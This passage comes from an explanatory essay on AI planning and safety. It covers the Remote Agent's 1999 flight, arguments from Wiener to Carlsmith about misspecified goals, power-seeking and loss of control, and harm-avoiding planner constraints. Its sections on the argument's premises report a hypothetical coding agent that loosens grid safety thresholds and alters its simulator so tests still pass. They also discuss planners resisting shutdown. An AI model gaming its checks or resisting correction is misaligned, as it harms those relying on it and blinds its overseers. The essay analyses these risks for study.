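The tests still missed some problems. They covered every pair of settings, but one failure depended on three: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next photographs, and the length of a turn. They were also designed for turns of at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. In most of the problems found late, the planner was working correctly but couldn't find a plan within its time limit.

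Two months before the flight, the mission's managers changed the requirements and the team replaced its six-day scenario with a two-day one. The spacecraft might need a new plan at any second of those two days, which gave 172,800 possible starting times. The team identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and tested 88 cases at or around them. The tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan in time for about 0.5% of starting times. The team prepared a procedure in case that happened.

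These methods could show that the planner would produce a plan consistent with the model. They could reveal a harm missing from the model only if an engineer noticed it in the commands or a simulator happened to include it.

### A week in May 1999

The team had intended to start with a 12-hour trial of a plan made on the ground. An unrelated spacecraft problem used up the time for that trial, so the Remote Agent went straight to the two-day scenario on 17 May.

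The planner immediately and unexpectedly backtracked far more than it had the day before, when it ran on a ground computer with what was supposed to be the same problem. It still produced a correct plan, and the team later traced the extra backtracking to a file of target asteroids that wasn't the same on the spacecraft as on the ground. Bernard and colleagues took this as evidence that the planner could cope with last-minute changes to its goals. That is fair, but the people supervising the planner were also wrong about which problem it was solving. Bernard and colleagues admit to some discomfort, which they compare to the objections of people who opposed autonomous spacecraft.

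The team couldn't count on a real breakdown during the experiment, so it fed the software false sensor readings. One set made the camera's power switch appear stuck on. The executive tried repeatedly to turn the camera off, until Livingstone diagnosed a failed switch. The executive then dropped the plan and put itself on standby, and the planner made a new plan that left the camera on. Two other simulated faults were designed to need only a repair. If a device stopped communicating, the software was to reset it. If a thruster valve stuck closed, Livingstone was to narrow the fault down to two valves and recommend a way of steering that worked whichever had failed.

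The real fault came on the morning of 18 May, when the Remote Agent didn't send a planned command to stop the ion engine. The executive ran several threads, or streams of instructions, at the same time. Programmers normally put an operation that other threads mustn't interrupt inside a "critical section", but one of these was missing from the code that carried out plans. Two threads could therefore race each other, and if they ran in the wrong order, each would wait forever for a signal from the other. This had never happened on the ground, although the threads had raced thousands of times.

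The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. The team used low-level commands to find out more, then ended the run. The team estimated that it had met about 70% of its objectives. The fault was in the executor, so the engine would have kept running even with a perfect planner.

The engineers soon wrote a correction, but the mission's managers refused to send it to the spacecraft because nobody had tested it enough. Instead, they accepted a new six-hour scenario that the team designed and tested overnight. It ran on 21 May with the faulty code still in place. During the run, a message about the engine was lost on its way to the Remote Agent, so the software's record of the engine no longer matched the real one. The team had known this could happen but had decided that protecting against it was beyond the scope of an experiment. The mismatch was harmless, and the run met the remaining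 objectives.

### Later missions

NASA later used an onboard planner called CASPER for much longer, running it on the Earth-observing satellite EO-1 from 2003 until the mission ended in 2017. Other software on the satellite searched its images for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, and CASPER could then change the schedule to photograph the site again. As on Deep Space 1, the planner sent its commands through ordinary flight software.

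In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars along routes that generative AI had planned. According to NASA, a model that processes both images and text used orbital images and slope data to propose waypoints. Engineers tested the resulting commands on a simulated copy of the rover before sending them. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. The planning method was much newer than the Remote Agent's, but the arrangement was more cautious because people checked the plan before the rover carried it out.

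### Why so little harm followed

The simplest explanation is that these planners could do very little and that people or other software could stop them. Several other conditions helped. Shakey and the Remote Agent both had nearly all of these conditions at once, so we can't tell from their record how much each one contributed.

In both projects, people wrote the goals and the model together by hand. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) argue that this usually keeps the two "in harmony", meaning that the goal covers exactly the parts of the modelled state that the designer wants to change or preserve. The Remote Agent fits this description closely. Only one or two people on the team knew how to write its goals, a skill that Bernard and colleagues call a "black art". The model still had errors. About 45% of the problem reports on the planner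 concerned its domain model, and fewer than 10% concerned the search program. But the people who set the goals at least knew what the model contained.

Learning the model from data would remove this protection. Someone who sends a robot across a room may not think of the vase in its way, whereas building the model by hand might have forced them to. They may not know which facts the model includes, or they may misread one. A learned fact called "small", for example, might apply to larger objects than they expect. Untrained users may also assume that the planner will respect social norms that the goal doesn't mention, such as not injuring people. Klassen and colleagues argue this without reporting experiments, so it is unclear how often such mistakes would happen. They also suggest that a learned model with a large vocabulary might represent whether the vase is broken, even if the user forgot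 about it, and the planner could then try to avoid breaking it. The learning program would have to record more of an action's effects than the task requires.

The goal can also be separated from the model without learning, if different people write each one. Bernard and colleagues wanted future mission planners, who wouldn't have built the model, to write the goals.

The planners' models also couldn't represent most harms. Shakey's model contained rooms, doors, walls, objects and the robot, but no people. As the vase example showed, such a gap can keep a planner from foreseeing an accident. It also keeps the planner from choosing some kinds of harm as a means to its goal. A planner can't include a step for getting a person out of the way if its model has no people in it. Similarly, the Remote Agent's planner kept track of the camera, the engine, the power supply and even its own planning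 sessions, but not the command that could shut it down, so none of its plans could contain a step chosen to block that command. A planner that could represent much more, whether through a learned model or a language model, would lose this protection. It could represent a harm, and whether it avoided or used that harm would depend on its goal and on the limits people had set.

The planners could take few actions. Shakey could drive and push things on nearly flat floors. The Remote Agent could have done more damage. A bad plan might have wasted fuel or sent the spacecraft off course for the asteroid it was due to pass in July, so the mission's managers limited the engine to about 12 hours of thrust. Giving planners more tools gives them more ways to reach a goal, as happened with the software agents of the 1990s, whose actions were computer commands. It also creates more combinations to test,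 and the Remote Agent's team had missed a failure that involved only three settings.

Search was also too slow for long plans. The Remote Agent took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan with 15 to 25 activities for the executive. A planner this limited is unlikely to find an elaborate, indirect route to its goal, and when it ran out of time the spacecraft could wait in standby. But part of the delay came from the hardware, a 20-megahertz processor that the planner shared with other software. Blackbox, from the same period, found its 105-action plan in six minutes. Slow search was therefore already becoming less of a barrier in the 1990s, and faster computers and better search methods have reduced it further. Blackbox's speed put nobody at risk because it was solving a test problem, but long plans become a concern when a machine can carry them out.

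Nothing in these environments opposed the planner. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson observed in *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (1972) that research had so far focused on single robots pursuing single goals in static environments. Shakey's closest thing to an opponent was a researcher who put a box in its path, and the designers wanted the robot to get round it. Deep Space 1 had to deal with faults, but not with anybody who wanted its plan to fail. A planner working among people or programs with other aims would face opposition. In Fikes's example, the robot finds a closed door and looks for another way in. It would do the same if somebody had shut the door to keep it out, because its model records only whether a door is open or closed. An execution monitor that makes a robot reliable in an empty laboratory could therefore make it hard to keep the robot out of a room in an occupied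 building.

Finally, people or safety layers protected against the worst effects of a planner's mistakes. Shakey had its reflexes, and the flight software on Deep Space 1 would have shut down the Remote Agent if it had responded too slowly to a fault. The clearest evidence that such protection mattered came when the controller froze, and the team noticed that the engine was still running and ended the experiment. The team had time to investigate first because nothing dangerous was about to happen. A machine in traffic, or a program making thousands of changes a minute, might do damage before anyone noticed.

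People may also remove this protection to save money. Bernard and colleagues told future project managers that the Remote Agent would cut costs by reducing the need for contact with the ground. The team had relied on that contact to discover that the controller had frozen and to stop it.

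## What is the argument that such planners become dangerous, and who made it?

The argument is that a program that chooses its own means to a goal may choose harmful ones if the people who wrote the goal left out something they care about, and that those people may find out too late to stop it. The program doesn't have to malfunction or want to hurt anyone. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published a version of this argument in 1960, six years before the Shakey project began.

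Fears of machines taking over are much older. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the blogger lukeprog (2012) traces them to Samuel Butler in 1863. Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands* describes robots that must guard people from harm and therefore interfere with every part of their lives. Wiener explained how something similar could happen with ordinary factory controls.

### The purpose put into the machine

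Around 1960, people heard both that computers might overwhelm humanity and that they only followed instructions literally. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) thought this literalness was itself a danger. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner could go bankrupt from a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

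Another example was a learning machine that decides when to launch missiles. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games with rules for scoring a victory. If those rules didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" in a war the country didn't survive. This case is closer to planning than the bottle factory, where anyone could have predicted the result, because the machine would find a strategy that nobody had written down.

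Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. A STRIPS goal for the same wish would require only that the man have the money at the end, and would leave everything else open, including whether his son is alive.

The other half of Wiener's argument was that although people might eventually be able to understand any machine, they might not do so until long after it had finished its task. An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because people may not learn in time that they should use it. Similarly, a patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand, because the brain doesn't receive signals about where the limbs are.

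Wiener therefore concluded that if we use a machine that acts too fast or too irrevocably for us to interfere, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". A badly stated goal matters much less in a slow machine that somebody is watching, such as Shakey.

### Samuel's reply

Wiener's evidence included a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener took this to mean that such machines are not completely under their makers' control. Samuel published a refutation in the same journal four months later. In the abridged version in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out nothing that people haven't put in. He says any intentions it seems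 to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules.

The point about the will is sound, and it weakens part of Wiener's article. Wiener took Butler's prediction of machine dominance seriously and compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up controlling their Roman masters. A slave has wishes of his own, which a checkers program lacks. But the objection doesn't affect Wiener's bottle factory example, because the factory bankrupts its owner without having any wishes.

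Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" describes what a planner produces well. When the coffee robot's planner selects "cross hall", it derives that step from the goal using rules a programmer wrote. But the programmer never intended the robot to break the vase. The phrase covers both what the programmer wrote and what the programmer wanted, and Wiener's argument is about the difference between them.

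A plan contains only what follows from the starting state, the actions, the goal and the search method, but people can't see everything that follows from what they put in. John McCarthy, who sided with Samuel on this question, wrote in 1976 that a program can do nothing in a second that its designer couldn't do in a year. A designer who needs a year to work out the result can't check it before the program acts. Bylander's proof suggests that for some planning problems no quick method of checking exists.

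Samuel's remaining claim is that a machine can't do anything until somebody has told it how to proceed. This describes planners poorly, because their programmers leave the choice of actions to the program.

Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern as "almost paranoid" and largely unjustified, since computers had done a great deal of good. Samuel also criticised Wiener for the opposite mistake in 1952, when he had been complacent about automation, partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited, and had not foreseen how fast they would improve.

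In 1981 the record of planners supported Samuel's view. But the planners of that time had few powers and simple models, and people could easily stop them, so their record is weak evidence about planners without those limits.

### Advice and operational powers

McCarthy made his 1976 remark in comments on a draft in which Minsky discussed the "HAL scenario". HAL is the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. McCarthy thought fiction was a poor guide to the danger because a story needs a conflict between roughly equal opponents, and its characters often have to miss something that most people would have noticed years earlier.

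McCarthy instead asked what a program has the power to do. Some programs only give advice, while others have *operational powers*, meaning they can act directly. People shouldn't give operational powers to a program they understand poorly where its actions could cause a disaster. Advice can also be unsafe, because people can take ideas from it or follow it trustingly.

This rule allows a poorly understood robot to work in a room of painted blocks but not to run a power station. It is harder to apply to cases in between, because McCarthy gave no test for when people understand a program well enough. The Remote Agent's engineers knew their software well, but it still froze in flight because of a fault they had missed.

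McCarthy also doubted that machines would have motives like ours. People don't usually have one overall goal that governs all their subgoals. They can come to pursue a subgoal for its own sake, and being tired may change what they want to pursue over the next five years. McCarthy considered it difficult and inappropriate to build programs that way. He thought a program could be made obedient, provided that it also had to fully inform its user of the consequences of every course of action it was considering. He still expected dangers, but different ones from those in science fiction.

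A classical planner comes close to this kind of obedience, because it drops a subgoal that no longer serves the goal. Giving the user the full picture is much harder. A planner can report only the consequences in its model, so the coffee robot can't warn anyone about the vase if the model omits it. A planner may also consider millions of partial plans, far more than a user could read. And the user needs time to study the consequences before the program acts, but Wiener feared people wouldn't have that time.

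### Leaving the means to a servant

In an epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) predicted that people would eventually stop writing programs step by step. Instead, they would express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. Minsky looked forward to this but thought it brought serious risks.

One risk was that people would no longer understand how their wishes would be carried out. Minsky argued that the greater the range of methods we leave to a servant, the more we expose ourselves to accidents in which we learn too late that the servant misread our goals. In the coffee errand, the vase is safe if the model contains only the corridor, but not once the hall is added.

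Minsky also thought people deceive themselves about their own wishes. He didn't believe we have pure, unmixed wishes inside us that only need the right words, though we assume this when we say "I know what I want, but I can't quite express it". If he was right, a better language for writing goals would solve only part of the problem, because the user may have no complete goal to write down.

Minsky saw the "ultimate risk" as a goal-achieving program that people had designed to make itself more powerful. Even slight carelessness in the design might then let the machine put its goals ahead of ours. The statistician I. J. Good had already described a related process in 1959, in which a machine good enough to design a better machine sets off an "explosion" of improvements. A planner that improved itself could gain actions and knowledge that no person had chosen to add. Minsky illustrated this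 risk with fictional examples, including HAL, and gave no evidence of how likely it was.

### Fixed objectives

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, traces the problem to the way researchers define intelligence. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Under this model, a machine is more intelligent the better its actions serve its objective. Russell's examples include a planner that finds the most efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal, and a program that learns a policy from rewards.

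*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, another essay by Russell, argues that this definition of intelligence is reasonable for people but that applying it to machines was a mistake. People have their own objectives, but a machine in the standard model depends on someone else to state its objective correctly. The essay's main example is the software that selects what people see on social media. If its objective is to get more clicks, it can do better by making users more predictable than by learning what they like. Russell raises the possibility that this contributes to political polarization.

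*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) repeats a simpler example from Russell's textbook. If people tell a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The objective should have been a clean floor. A mathematical proof wouldn't have caught this mistake, because engineers can prove that a machine satisfies its specification but not that the specification captures what they want. Nobody has a formal definition of what they want.

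Russell accepts Samuel's point that the objectives come from people. He argues that a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't state their preferences completely and correctly. The machine doesn't have to become conscious and invent its own goals. Russell sees very little chance that people will state their preferences well enough once AI systems leave the laboratory, and he considers a loss of control almost inevitable if the field keeps to the standard model.

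The vacuum cleaner example supports a much weaker conclusion than that, because the owner can see the dirt on the floor and switch the machine off. Predicting a catastrophe requires further assumptions about what the machine can do.

### Three conditions for a larger danger

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out such assumptions in a long report about AI systems that seek power over people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on systems that meet three conditions:

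- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: its model is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or lost power over people and its surroundings.

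A system with strategic awareness could predict, about as accurately as a person, what would happen if it resisted being switched off, and it would use that knowledge when planning.

The coffee robot meets only the planning condition. A system that uses classical planning methods, such as searching through sequences of actions or working backwards from a goal, meets this condition if it also acts on the results. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans too, but its model covers only the Go board. A program that writes a business plan on request doesn't meet the condition, because it isn't choosing the plan to promote an objective of its own.

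Carlsmith then argues in six steps. First, by 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build such systems. Second, there will be strong incentives to do so. Third, systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. Fourth, some systems will seek power in these ways and do great damage. Fifth, this power-seeking will grow until people permanently lose control. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, and called the original estimate highly unstable.

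The report concentrates on power because other kinds of harm are easier to contain. A system that doesn't try to gain power, such as the bottle factory, can do only as much damage as its existing powers allow, and it won't resist when people step in.

In a later essay, Carlsmith admits that one step of his argument, that power is useful for almost any goal, was too vague. A system with some reason to seek power may still have better options, depending on its chance of success, what it would have to do along the way, what happens if it fails, and how well it can do without seeking power. For example, a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from breaking into other computers. Carlsmith thinks AI agents already meet many of the argument's conditions about planning and motivation, but finds it much less clear that seeking power would be their best option.

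### The argument in five premises

The general argument about planners needs less than Carlsmith's. It goes as follows:

1. A planner selects actions only by the goal, costs and rewards in its problem description. *This is conceptual.*
2. The goals people write leave out most of what they care about. *This needs evidence.*
3. A better model and more actions bring more harmful plans within a planner's reach. *This is partly conceptual, but whether the planner will choose those plans needs evidence.*
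4. Operational powers turn plans into events. *This is conceptual, but how much power people give to planners is a question of fact.*
5. People may notice the harm, or react to it, too late. *This needs evidence.*

Together these premises imply that a capable planner with operational powers could do serious harm that nobody asked for, while working exactly as designed. They don't show how often this would happen.

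Premise 1 describes how planners work and explains why the coffee robot can still cross the hall when its planner predicts that the vase will break. It applies to other AI systems only if they choose their actions in a similar way.

Premise 2 depends on what a planner does with an incomplete goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several features of the world and a program whose objective mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one feature can mean having less of another. The paper identifies the exact conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad. The results improve if the objective can refer to the whole state or if the person can revise it along the way. An incomplete goal is therefore most dangerous when the program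 never stops pursuing it, as in a factory that maximises its output of bottles, whereas the coffee errand ends when the coffee arrives.

The conceptual part of premise 3 is that adding an action to a model can create new plans but never removes existing ones. The new plans may be safe, though. If somebody adds a shortcut that avoids the vase, the coffee robot will take it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable planner will tend to choose harmful plans. In their main example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for keeping outages rare and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that the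 software still passes. Both changes raise its score and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. An agent that acted at random would probably do little harm, because it would struggle to get any code change accepted.

Their theorem turns this into a question of information. Let V₀ be the best average result, measured by what people really want, that an agent can achieve without knowing anything about the world or people's wishes. Let V be a threshold below V₀, and count anything worse as a catastrophe. Finally, let ε be a number close to the value that results when a fully capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect ε to be near zero, because such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary score. To keep a fully capable agent above the threshold, its objective must contain at least

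(1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where this chance is highest. An outcome is a whole future history, so p is usually tiny.

Suppose that V = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p is one in a million. The expression in square brackets is then about 2.3, so the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Reducing ε to one in a billion raises the minimum only to about 14 million bits. Marklund and colleagues suggest, however, that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that nobody could write a safe objective depends on these rough guesses.

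The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who minds a broken vase probably also minds a broken window. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the difficulty remains, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information can do better than V₀ if designers limit how hard the agent optimises it. Their work supports premise 3 for extremely capable agents but does not show how capable an agent must be for the premise to hold.

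Premise 4 is the one people control most directly, because they decide which planners are allowed to act in the real world. Commercial pressure works against caution, since a planner that can act saves more labour than one whose plans somebody has to check.

The evidence for premise 5 must come from particular machines and settings. On Deep Space 1, the engineers noticed the frozen controller and had time to investigate. The grid operator in Marklund and colleagues' example might see nothing wrong until the blackout, because the agent has altered the thresholds and tests that would have given a warning. If a planner also worked to keep people from stopping it, a problem discovered late could be impossible to correct. Carlsmith's argument, unlike Wiener's, depends on that possibility.

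## How can a plan that reaches its goal still do harm, and can a planner be made to avoid it?

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes two plans that reach their goals but do damage. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed, but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to get a disk below 90% full succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. Each plan ends in a state that satisfies the goal, which is all a classical planner checks.

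Etzioni's group at the University of Washington was already building such software agents, called "softbots" (software robots), whose actions were ordinary Unix commands. A softbot could search through old mail or compress files to save space. It could also delete files with the command rm, so it could destroy months of somebody's work even though it had no physical body.

The paper takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must not injure people, even if someone orders it to. Weld and Etzioni wanted a definition of harm that a planner could check quickly. They considered scoring every possible state by how good it is, but the planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case would mean examining every plan. Proving that each action is harmless would also take too long. They settled for two simple kinds of constraint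 that they could add to an existing planner.

### Constraints that override orders, and constraints that don't

The constraint dont-disturb(C) tells the agent never to make C false. A user could protect files with

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

where ∨ means "or" and f stands for any file. Every file must either be on a backup tape or still exist on the disk. This kind of constraint overrides orders, so an agent that can free space only by deleting files without a backup has to refuse.

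To define this exactly, let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th of n actions. Let Cθ be the constraint with particular things filled in, such as paper.tex for f. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the blanks,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The symbol ⊨ means "implies". The agent must not break anything that was in order at the start, but it doesn't have to fix what was already wrong. If a user wants certain files kept private and one of them is already public, the agent can leave it public. Dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

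For the coffee robot, dont-disturb(vase intact) differs slightly from adding "vase intact" to the goal. If the vase is already broken when the robot starts, the extended goal is impossible to reach, but the constraint has no effect. And if the robot knew how to glue vases, it could break the vase, repair it and still reach the extended goal, but it would violate the constraint.

Weld and Etzioni's other constraint, restore(C), only requires the agent to clean up by the time it finishes. It suits jobs such as closing drawers or recompressing files that the agent had to open. A plan satisfies restore(C), given a goal G, if for every θ

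if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ,

where ¬ means "not". Only the final state Wₙ counts, and the goal takes priority if the two conflict. An agent whose user asks for an uncompressed file should leave that file uncompressed.

### Checking every new action

Partial-order planners already check whether a new action threatens a causal link. Weld and Etzioni extended that check to harm. Before adding an action, the planner compares each of its effects E with each constraint C and calculates violation(E, C), the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. For example, if the constraint protects "P or Q" and the action makes P false, the result is "not Q", because losing P matters only if Q is false as well. If the result is "false", there is no conflict. Otherwise the planner has four possible responses:

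- *Disavow*: if the effect was already true in the initial state, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it.
- *Confront*: some effects happen only under certain conditions. If crossing the hall broke the vase only when the robot was moving fast, the planner could add the action together with a subgoal of moving slowly.
- *Evade*: the planner adds a subgoal which ensures that the condition returned by the test will be false once the action is over.
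- *Refuse*: the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to achieve the same subgoal.

Suppose the softbot could delete paper.tex to free some space. Afterwards paper.tex would no longer be a file, and the test returns "paper.tex is not written to tape". The planner can't disavow this effect, because the file exists in the initial state. It can't confront it either, because rm deletes the file unconditionally. But it can evade the problem by making "paper.tex is written to tape" a subgoal, so that the plan archives the file before deleting it. If there is no tape drive, the planner does not add the deletion. It looks for something else to remove, such as a file that is already on tape, and leaves the disk full if it finds nothing.

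Each test is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Their impact on the search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer plans to examine, which can make planning faster, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop searching.

### Cleaning up

The planner handles restore constraints in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring tidiness. It then runs the same test on each action in the plan and adds a cleanup goal for every mess it finds. Cleaning can make a new mess, such as when someone wipes crumbs off a counter onto a clean floor, so the planner also has to check the actions it adds in this phase. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it abandons it and moves to the next.

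The two-phase method can fail even when a tidy plan exists. Suppose the coffee robot has the constraint restore(vase intact). In the first phase, its planner chooses Plan A, through the hall, because it is shorter. In the second phase, it needs an intact vase at the end, finds no action that mends one, and fails. The corridor was open, but the second phase can only add to the plan, not change the route. Weld and Etzioni recognised this problem. The planner could go back to its earlier choices, but it might then have to search through every way of reaching the goal. They had not met the problem in the cases they studied, and thought this was because people can undo most actions in software and kitchens. Their reasoning supports using restore constraints for compressed files, but not for vases, which the robot can't mend.

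They also left several larger questions open. One is how much damage to allow when a goal can't be reached without some. To find the plan that wastes least, a planner may have to compare every possible plan. Asimov's rule also says that a robot must not allow harm through inaction, but an agent obeying this might tidy up while people were still working, or neglect its own job to look out for dangers. Finally, the method keeps the assumptions of classical planning, including full knowledge of the initial state. If a softbot wrongly records that paper.tex is on tape, its plan to delete the file will pass its own test, and it will delete the only copy.

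### Counting changes nobody asked for

A dont-disturb constraint protects only what somebody thought to list. Klassen and colleagues looked for a way to limit other damage too. They define a side effect as any change caused by a plan but not specified in the goal. The simplest kind, a *fluent side effect*, is a fluent whose final value differs from its initial value even though the goal didn't specify that change. A plan is *fluent-preserving* if no other plan for the same goal has fewer fluent side effects.

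In the coffee errand, Plan A has four fluent side effects: the robot is in the office, it is no longer in the kitchen, the coffee is no longer in the kitchen, and the vase is no longer intact. Plan B has only the first three. A planner that minimises side effects therefore chooses Plan B, the corridor route, although nobody has specified that vases matter.

Existing planners can do this without any change to their search methods, because Klassen and colleagues rewrite the problem as one of finding the cheapest plan:

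1. The ordinary actions now cost nothing.
2. Once the goal holds, the planner can use a new action called "end", after which it can't use the ordinary actions any more.
3. The planner then has to account for every fluent outside the goal. This is free if the fluent has its original value, and costs 1 if the value has changed.

Plan A costs 4 in the new problem and Plan B costs 3. Ordinary actions add nothing to a plan's cost, so the planner would choose the corridor even if it were a kilometre long.

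However, counting changes treats them all alike. The coffee has to leave the kitchen, and nobody minds where the robot ends up. If the robot could walk back, this planner would always send it back to the kitchen, because that would remove two of the three remaining "side effects". Klassen and colleagues therefore propose looking at what a plan prevents other people, animals or machines from doing afterwards. A plan has a *goal side effect* if somebody could have reached a goal before and no longer can. It has a *policy side effect* if somebody's existing way of reaching the goal no longer works, even though another way may still be open.

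The main example is a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, but neither animal can enter an oily square. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean as many as three squares, and if it chooses them well, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain by a new route.

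The planner gets a list H of possible future goals Ĝ, each belonging to some agent i and having a weight w. It looks for the plan π with the lowest score

Σ w(Ĝ, i) × [i can no longer reach Ĝ after π],

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The weight could be the probability that somebody will want that goal next. Klassen and colleagues turn this, too, into a search for the cheapest plan. After the truck has reached the factory, a special action copies the state. The planner then tries to reach each animal's goal from that state, and restores the copy before moving on to the next goal. It pays the weight of any goal it can't reach.

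They tested the methods on twelve problems. Three of them show how the results varied:

| Problem | Ordinary planning | Fewest changed facts | Fewest blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 goals blocked, 0.5 s | 3 goals blocked, 20.2 s | 1 goal blocked, 38.0 s |
| Painting floor tiles (a) | 0 goals blocked, 0.5 s | 1 goal blocked, 16.9 s | 0 goals blocked, 56.4 s |
| Storing crates (c) | 2 goals blocked, 0.4 s | 0 goals blocked, 7.0 s | 0 goals blocked, 16.2 s |

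Protecting goals directly worked in all three, but it made planning about 40 to 110 times slower. That slowdown excludes the time needed to rewrite the problem. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in the crate problem by adding irrelevant duplicates, the rewriting time rose from under a second to 48.5 seconds. In seven of the twelve problems, the ordinary plan blocked none of the listed goals.

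In the tile problem, reducing the number of changed facts from six to two made another agent's goal unreachable. The domain's rules, which Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues set out in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, suggest how this can happen. No robot can stand on a painted tile, so where a robot stops can determine which tiles are still within reach. Simply counting changed facts gives the robot's position no more weight than any other fact.

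Protecting goals has limits too. The planner protects only the goals on its list, and might do more damage to goals that aren't on the list to save those that are. The method also assumes that other agents wait until the robot has finished. With a different aim, the same technique could find plans that deliberately restrict what other people can do.

### A price or a ban

As the slippery hall example showed, a penalty protects the vase only if it outweighs the disadvantages of the detour. In the original errand, any penalty above 1 is enough for the planner to choose Plan B over Plan A.

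If the corridor is locked, Plan A is the only plan left, and a planner that has to reach the goal will return it however large the penalty is. Under dont-disturb(vase intact), no plan is acceptable, so the robot doesn't deliver the coffee. That seems right if delivering it would mean running somebody over, but not if the robot is bringing urgent medicine past a cheap vase. A penalty lets the designers express such differences, but they have to put a number on each kind of damage.

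Researchers have since made bans easier to use. The planner in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) learns during its search which states lead inevitably to a forbidden condition, so it can stop exploring those states early. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets users write prohibitions for a robot in everyday language. The system translates these into temporal logic, which can express what must always or never happen, and removes unsafe actions proposed by a language model. It kept strictly to its constraints in a simulated home and on a real robot.

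Some rules fall between a penalty and a ban. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) translates laws into constraints on a robot's movements. It assumes that violations will occur, so it uses a logic in which a robot that breaks one obligation can still comply with the law, much as a driver who damages a parked car can still comply by leaving a note. Under such rules, a coffee robot might cross the hall in an emergency, break a vase, and then have to report it.

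### Penalties for reducing what is possible

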